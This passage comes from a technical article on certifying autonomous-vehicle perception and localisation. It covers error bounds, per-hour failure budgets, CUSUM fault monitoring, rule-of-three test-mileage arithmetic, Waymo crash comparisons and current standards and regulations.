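The three approaches make very different demands on their error bounds:

| Work | What the safety argument needs | Source of the bound | Measured coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | Errors within the bounds for the whole run in 95% of runs | Conformal calibration on runs | 95.2% and 97.5% of runs |
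| Miao and colleagues | True state always in the set | Spread of a Bayesian network | 91.2% of test data |
| Leeman and colleagues | Error always within the envelope | Curve fitted with exceptions | 99% of test states |

Only the conformal bounds satisfy the assumption of the proof that uses them. In the other two papers, the proof assumes a perfect bound but the experiment uses an imperfect one.

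### Compared with a protection level

Conformal prediction treats faults like any other error, so a misread lane line is a large score. If one camera estimate in 1,000 is off by 5 m, a bound with a miss rate of 1% can leave these errors uncovered, but at a miss rate of 0.01% the bound grows to about 5 m. With the same fault rate, the three-source car had a protection level of 0.58 m for a budget of 10⁻⁷, whatever the size of the faults, but that calculation required Gaussian errors, a known fault rate and a list of fault combinations. Conformal prediction covers bias, heavy tails and errors shared by several keypoints without a model of them, as long as they occur in the calibration data.

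Conformal bounds are also harder to combine. Independent Gaussian errors partly cancel in an average, and the protection level calculation accounts for this. Two conformal bounds with a miss rate of 1% each guarantee only that both hold at least 98% of the time, so the bound on the sum of the errors is the full sum of the two bounds.

Redundancy can still reduce the data cost. Suppose engineers calibrate the camera, the lidar and the satellite receiver on separate data, each with the same bound $t$ and miss rate $p$. If at least two of the three estimates lie within $t$ of the true position, so does the median of the three. The median can therefore be off by more than $t$ only if two sources miss at once. If they miss independently,

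$$P(\text{median off by more than } t) \le 3p^2$$

For a budget of 10⁻⁷, $p$ can be 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, which requires about 5,500 calibration examples per source instead of ten million. With the original errors of the three-source example, $t$ would be about 0.38 m, the same as with solution separation, although this calculation uses neither a Gaussian model nor a separate fault rate.

As with any redundant channels, the budget holds only if the sources miss independently. If one miss in a hundred has a cause that affects two sources, they miss together about 18 times as often as the budget allows. Calibrating each source separately does not reveal this, because each can meet its own miss rate on average even if all three miss mainly in the same heavy rain.

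## From a bound per image to a failure rate per hour of driving

A protection level applies to one estimate, but safety targets for road vehicles apply to an hour or a mile of driving. Reid and colleagues allow localisation about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. A camera that records 10 images a second supplies 36,000 estimates in that hour. If each image is a separate chance to fail, the permitted probability per image is

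$$\frac{10^{-8}}{36{,}000} \approx 2.8\times10^{-13}$$

The budget of 10⁻⁷ per estimate in the three-source example is far looser than this. At 36,000 estimates an hour, it permits one failure every 280 hours, or about one a month for a taxi that drives ten hours a day.

Under the stricter budget, the monitor also has to list double faults among the car's three sources. Their probability, 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, was negligible before but is now about 1,000 times the whole budget. With these faults included, the bound from solution separation rises from 0.38 m to 0.70 m, more than twice the city-street limit.

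### Errors that last for many images

Treating every image as a separate chance is too pessimistic, because successive images show almost the same scene. A tar seam that misleads a network in one image usually misleads it in the next one too, so failures come in episodes. If failures affect a share $p$ of all images and an average episode lasts $D$ seconds, the number of episodes per hour is

$$\frac{3600\,p}{D}$$

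| Average length of a failure | Failures per hour if $p = 10^{-7}$ | Largest $p$ for 10⁻⁸ failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s (one image) | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 1 s | 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹² |
| 10 s | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |

If each failure lasts ten seconds, the allowed failure rate per image is 100 times higher, but each failure is more dangerous. A single wrong image hardly affects the steering, while a half-metre error that lasts ten seconds can keep a car on the wrong course for 83 m at 30 km/h.

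Correlation matters less for the nominal part of the bound. For a smooth Gaussian error whose correlation after a time $t$ is $e^{-t^2/2T^2}$, a formula that S. O. Rice derived in the 1940s gives the rate at which the error passes $k$ standard deviations in either direction:

$$\nu = \frac{1}{\pi T}\,e^{-k^2/2}$$

To keep this rate at 10⁻⁸ per hour, $k$ must be 7.1 for $T = 1$ s and 6.8 for $T = 10$ s, compared with 7.3 if every image were independent. The margin barely shrinks because the Gaussian tail is steep. All three values require the Gaussian overbound to hold out to about seven standard deviations, and no feasible test can confirm that it does.

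In testing, correlation reduces the evidence. If the correlation between errors falls by a constant factor $\rho$ from each image to the next, $N$ images determine the average error about as well as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.99$, an hour of driving is worth about 180 images instead of 36,000. A miscalibrated camera affects the whole drive, and then the drive counts as a single sample. Engineers who do not know how long errors last should therefore assume short failures when they calculate risk and long ones when they count test samples.

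### Time to alert and tests over several images

If the time to alert is one second, the monitor has about ten images in which to detect a fault. The most dangerous fault in the three-source example passes a single test about one time in nine. It would pass ten tests in a row with a probability of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ if the noise were independent from image to image. But if the noise stays the same throughout the second, all ten tests give the same result, and the probability is still about one in nine.

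A sequential monitor adds up weak evidence from several images. The best-known version is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. Let $z_t$ be a residual scaled so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 when nothing is wrong. The monitor calculates

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\ S_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5\right)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ passes a threshold. Ordinary noise keeps pulling the sum back to zero, while a lasting fault makes it climb. With independent noise, 10 images a second and one false alarm every ten hours, a standard approximation gives these average times to an alarm:

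| Shift that the fault causes in $z_t$ | Test of each image alone | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 8 minutes | 2.2 s |
| 2 standard deviations | 18 s | 0.8 s |
| 3 standard deviations | 1.6 s | 0.5 s |

The improvement is large, but the smallest fault still takes longer than one second to detect, so the protection level has to cover that fault. Correlated noise also makes the sum drift upwards when there is no fault. To prevent extra false alarms, engineers would have to raise the threshold and accept slower detection.

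Emergency braking leaves even less time. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, assumes that the car starts to brake within 0.1 s and reaches its full deceleration of 6 m/s² another 0.3 s later. If a pedestrian steps into the lane of a car driving at speed $v$, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is at least

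$$\frac{v}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.1\ \text{s} + \frac{0.3\ \text{s}}{2}$$

At 60 km/h this is 1.64 s. The 0.1 s allowance covers one image at 10 images a second, and the vehicle would travel another 5 m while waiting for three more.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in any given hour with probability $p$, independently of other hours. The probability that it completes $n$ hours without a failure is

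$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

This equals 5% when $np = \ln 20 \approx 3.0$. If the true rate were above $3/n$, a flawless test would therefore happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three: no failure in $n$ independent hours supports a rate below $3/n$ at 95% confidence. A rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour requires

$$n = \frac{3}{10^{-8}} = 3\times10^8 \text{ hours}$$

or about 34,000 years of continuous driving by one car. Waymo, the robotaxi company that belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, operates about 4,000 cars, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Driving day and night, they would need more than eight years.

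One failure during the test raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7, and three failures raise it to 7.8. The rule also assumes that the failure rate stays constant. Strictly speaking, engineers must restart the count for every new version of a network unless they can show that it is no worse than the old one.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) made this problem widely known with *Driving to Safety*. American drivers then had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it was no worse. They calculated that this would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour. Estimating the fleet's fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. They concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test driving alone before releasing them for public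 use.

The arithmetic still holds, but driving 275 million miles is now feasible. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It does not publish a separate fatality rate, because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison.

### What prior knowledge can save

The rule of three ignores what engineers knew before the test. A Bayesian calculation can include that knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution for the failure rate, and a convenient choice can make the result far too optimistic. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The engineers state only one belief, such as "we are 90% sure that the rate is at most $\varepsilon$", and the method uses the least favourable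 prior distribution that fits it.

For a test without failures, the least favourable prior is easy to find. It places the trusted share $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$, the worst rate that the belief allows, and the rest just above the target rate $p$, where a flawless test does least to rule it out. After $n$ hours without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most $p$ is therefore at least

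$$\frac{\theta\,e^{-n\varepsilon}}{\theta\,e^{-n\varepsilon} + (1-\theta)\,e^{-np}}$$

For a target of 10⁻⁸ per hour and $\varepsilon = 10^{-9}$, reaching 95% confidence takes:

| Confidence before the test that the rate is at most 10⁻⁹ | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 × 10⁸ |
| 50% | 3.3 × 10⁸ |
| 70% | 2.3 × 10⁸ |
| 90% | 8.3 × 10⁷ |
| Rule of three, no prior | 3.0 × 10⁸ |

The Bayesian figure is a probability for the failure rate itself, while the rule of three describes how often a system with too high a failure rate would still complete the test without a failure. In practice, however, a strong prior shortens the required test by a factor of three or four, and a weak one does not shorten it.

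The method also cannot supply the prior. For a perception network, users would have to justify 90% confidence in a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and nobody has confirmed even the assumed fault rate of 10⁻⁴ per runway keypoint. Design analysis and simulation may justify such confidence in simple components, but for a network that would depend on how well the simulated images represent real roads.

A single failure can reduce the guaranteed confidence to zero. The belief that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$ is consistent with a rate of exactly zero, so the least favourable prior can put all the probability assigned to that belief at zero. A system with a failure rate of zero cannot fail, so one observed failure eliminates all of that probability. Zhao and colleagues therefore let engineers add a lower limit on the rate, which the engineers must also justify.

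Counting less severe events can also shorten a test. At a UN meeting in October 2026, the European Commission presented research on warning signs such as short following distances. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises regulatory documents, reports that the research used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Near-crashes were less than four times as common as crashes in this data, so counting them would not shorten a test by the several orders of magnitude needed. For perception, a test could similarly count errors beyond half the alert limit, but predicting larger errors from these again requires an assumption about the tail of the error distribution. Testing redundant channels separately shortens the test much more, provided the channels fail independently.

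### What driverless crash rates show

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, and gives more weight to the places where its cars drive most. The figures for 271.3 million miles are:

| Outcome | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% |
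| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | −82% |

The first row corresponds to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Chance cannot explain this gap, since even the upper 95% confidence limit on the crash rate is about 0.03 per million miles, a seventh of the human rate.

An independent study also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but by a smaller margin. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers. The researchers examined federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. Injury crashes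 were 81% less frequent, close to Waymo's own figure. The overall reduction was 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

Critics of the comparison with average drivers argue, according to Infobae, that the human figures include old cars and distracted drivers, so the difference may come mainly from automatic emergency braking. This objection is fair but probably doesn't explain most of the difference. Waymo cites an insurance study of 25 million miles in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

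Empty cars are another possible distortion, because they have nobody inside to injure and so lower the injury rate. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars had no passenger for nearly half of their miles in recent California data. But the lack of passengers does not affect airbag deployments, which fell by the same 82%.

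There is therefore good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on the streets where they operate. This evidence does not cover snow, which rarely falls in those cities, or freeways, which the comparison leaves out.

### Why a low crash rate does not validate a bound

Crash reports do not record the true error or the protection level. Most failures of a perception bound cause no crash, because the lane beside the car is empty, another driver makes room, or the next image corrects the mistake.

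At an average of 25 miles per hour, Waymo's 271.3 million miles amount to about 10.9 million hours. Suppose a localisation bound failed once in 1,000 hours and one failure in 100,000 caused a serious crash. The fleet would have had about 10,900 failures but only 0.1 expected serious crashes from them, so its crash record would probably look the same as with a perfect bound.

Waymo's record gives an upper bound on the failure rate if we know what share of failures lead to crashes. Reid and colleagues assume one fatal crash per hundred localisation failures. At most three of Waymo's crashes can have been fatal, which supports a fatal crash rate below 7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 95% confidence. Under Reid and colleagues' assumption, localisation failures occur less than 7 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, or less than once in 14,000 hours. This bound is 7,000 times the target of 10⁻⁸, and it depends on the assumed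 one-in-a-hundred ratio, the least certain number in the scheme.

Crash counts also mix causes. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes* reviewed 45 serious crashes and found that the one most clearly Waymo's fault was a mechanical failure in which a wheel came off. Waymo's totals combine every software version it has used without a driver, while a protection level applies to one version of one network. Waymo decides whether a release is safe enough with a separate safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence, rather than with these results.

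The same fleet could provide more direct evidence if some of its cars carried an independent reference system, because engineers could then plot true errors against protection levels on a Stanford diagram. Even if all 10.9 million hours had produced such data with no failures, they could not support a claim of a failure rate below 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

### What standards and regulations require

None of the main standards or regulations appears to set a numerical limit on the probability of undetected perception error. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when no part is broken, such as a working camera network missing a pedestrian. It requires manufacturers to define their own acceptance criteria and derive test targets from them. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) gives guidance on the safety of AI components in road vehicles, and ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the design and testing of automated driving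 systems. Both concern the development process and the safety argument, and neither sets a universal error rate.

ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics, sets a target of 10⁻⁸ per hour for random hardware failures at its strictest safety level. The target does not cover errors that a network makes on working hardware, such as mistaking a tar seam for a lane line.

The United Nations vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, officials expect them to take effect in January 2027. The rules consist of UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that recognise each other's approvals, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, for a second group that includes the United States and China. Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk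 and must monitor it in service.

According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft regulation requires a system to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". Under a proposed amendment to the guidance, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they determine that level, with no single method preferred. The law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), likewise describes a safety case instead of a single performance threshold.

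The drawback of this flexibility is that two manufacturers can meet the same rule with very different evidence about perception. In a paper that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment provisions. Japan proposed a review of how the rules should treat end-to-end systems, in which one network does everything from perception to driving decisions. Such a network may not output a position or a list of objects, so there may be no estimate to which a protection level could apply.

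The US road safety agency, NHTSA, has begun to update its voluntary guidance on automated driving. It opened a year-long public consultation on 31 July 2026, and the proposed topics include safety cases and testing methods. The binding rule changes it announced in September 2025 concern equipment such as gear displays, windscreen wipers and lamps in cars without manual controls. Companies must report crashes, but IIHS points out that they do not have to report how far their cars have driven, so outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo.

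The European Union comes closest to setting a numerical target. Its 2022 regulation counts missed and false detections among the hazards that manufacturers must control. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation as an indicative target for the whole system, though manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) has since amended the 2022 regulation.

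An engineer could turn the footnote into a perception target by dividing it the way Reid and colleagues divided theirs. Localisation would be allowed 5 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, which is 50 times looser than 10⁻⁸. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take six million failure-free hours, or about 150 million miles at 25 miles per hour. A large robotaxi fleet can drive that far, but it would also have to measure its true position errors.
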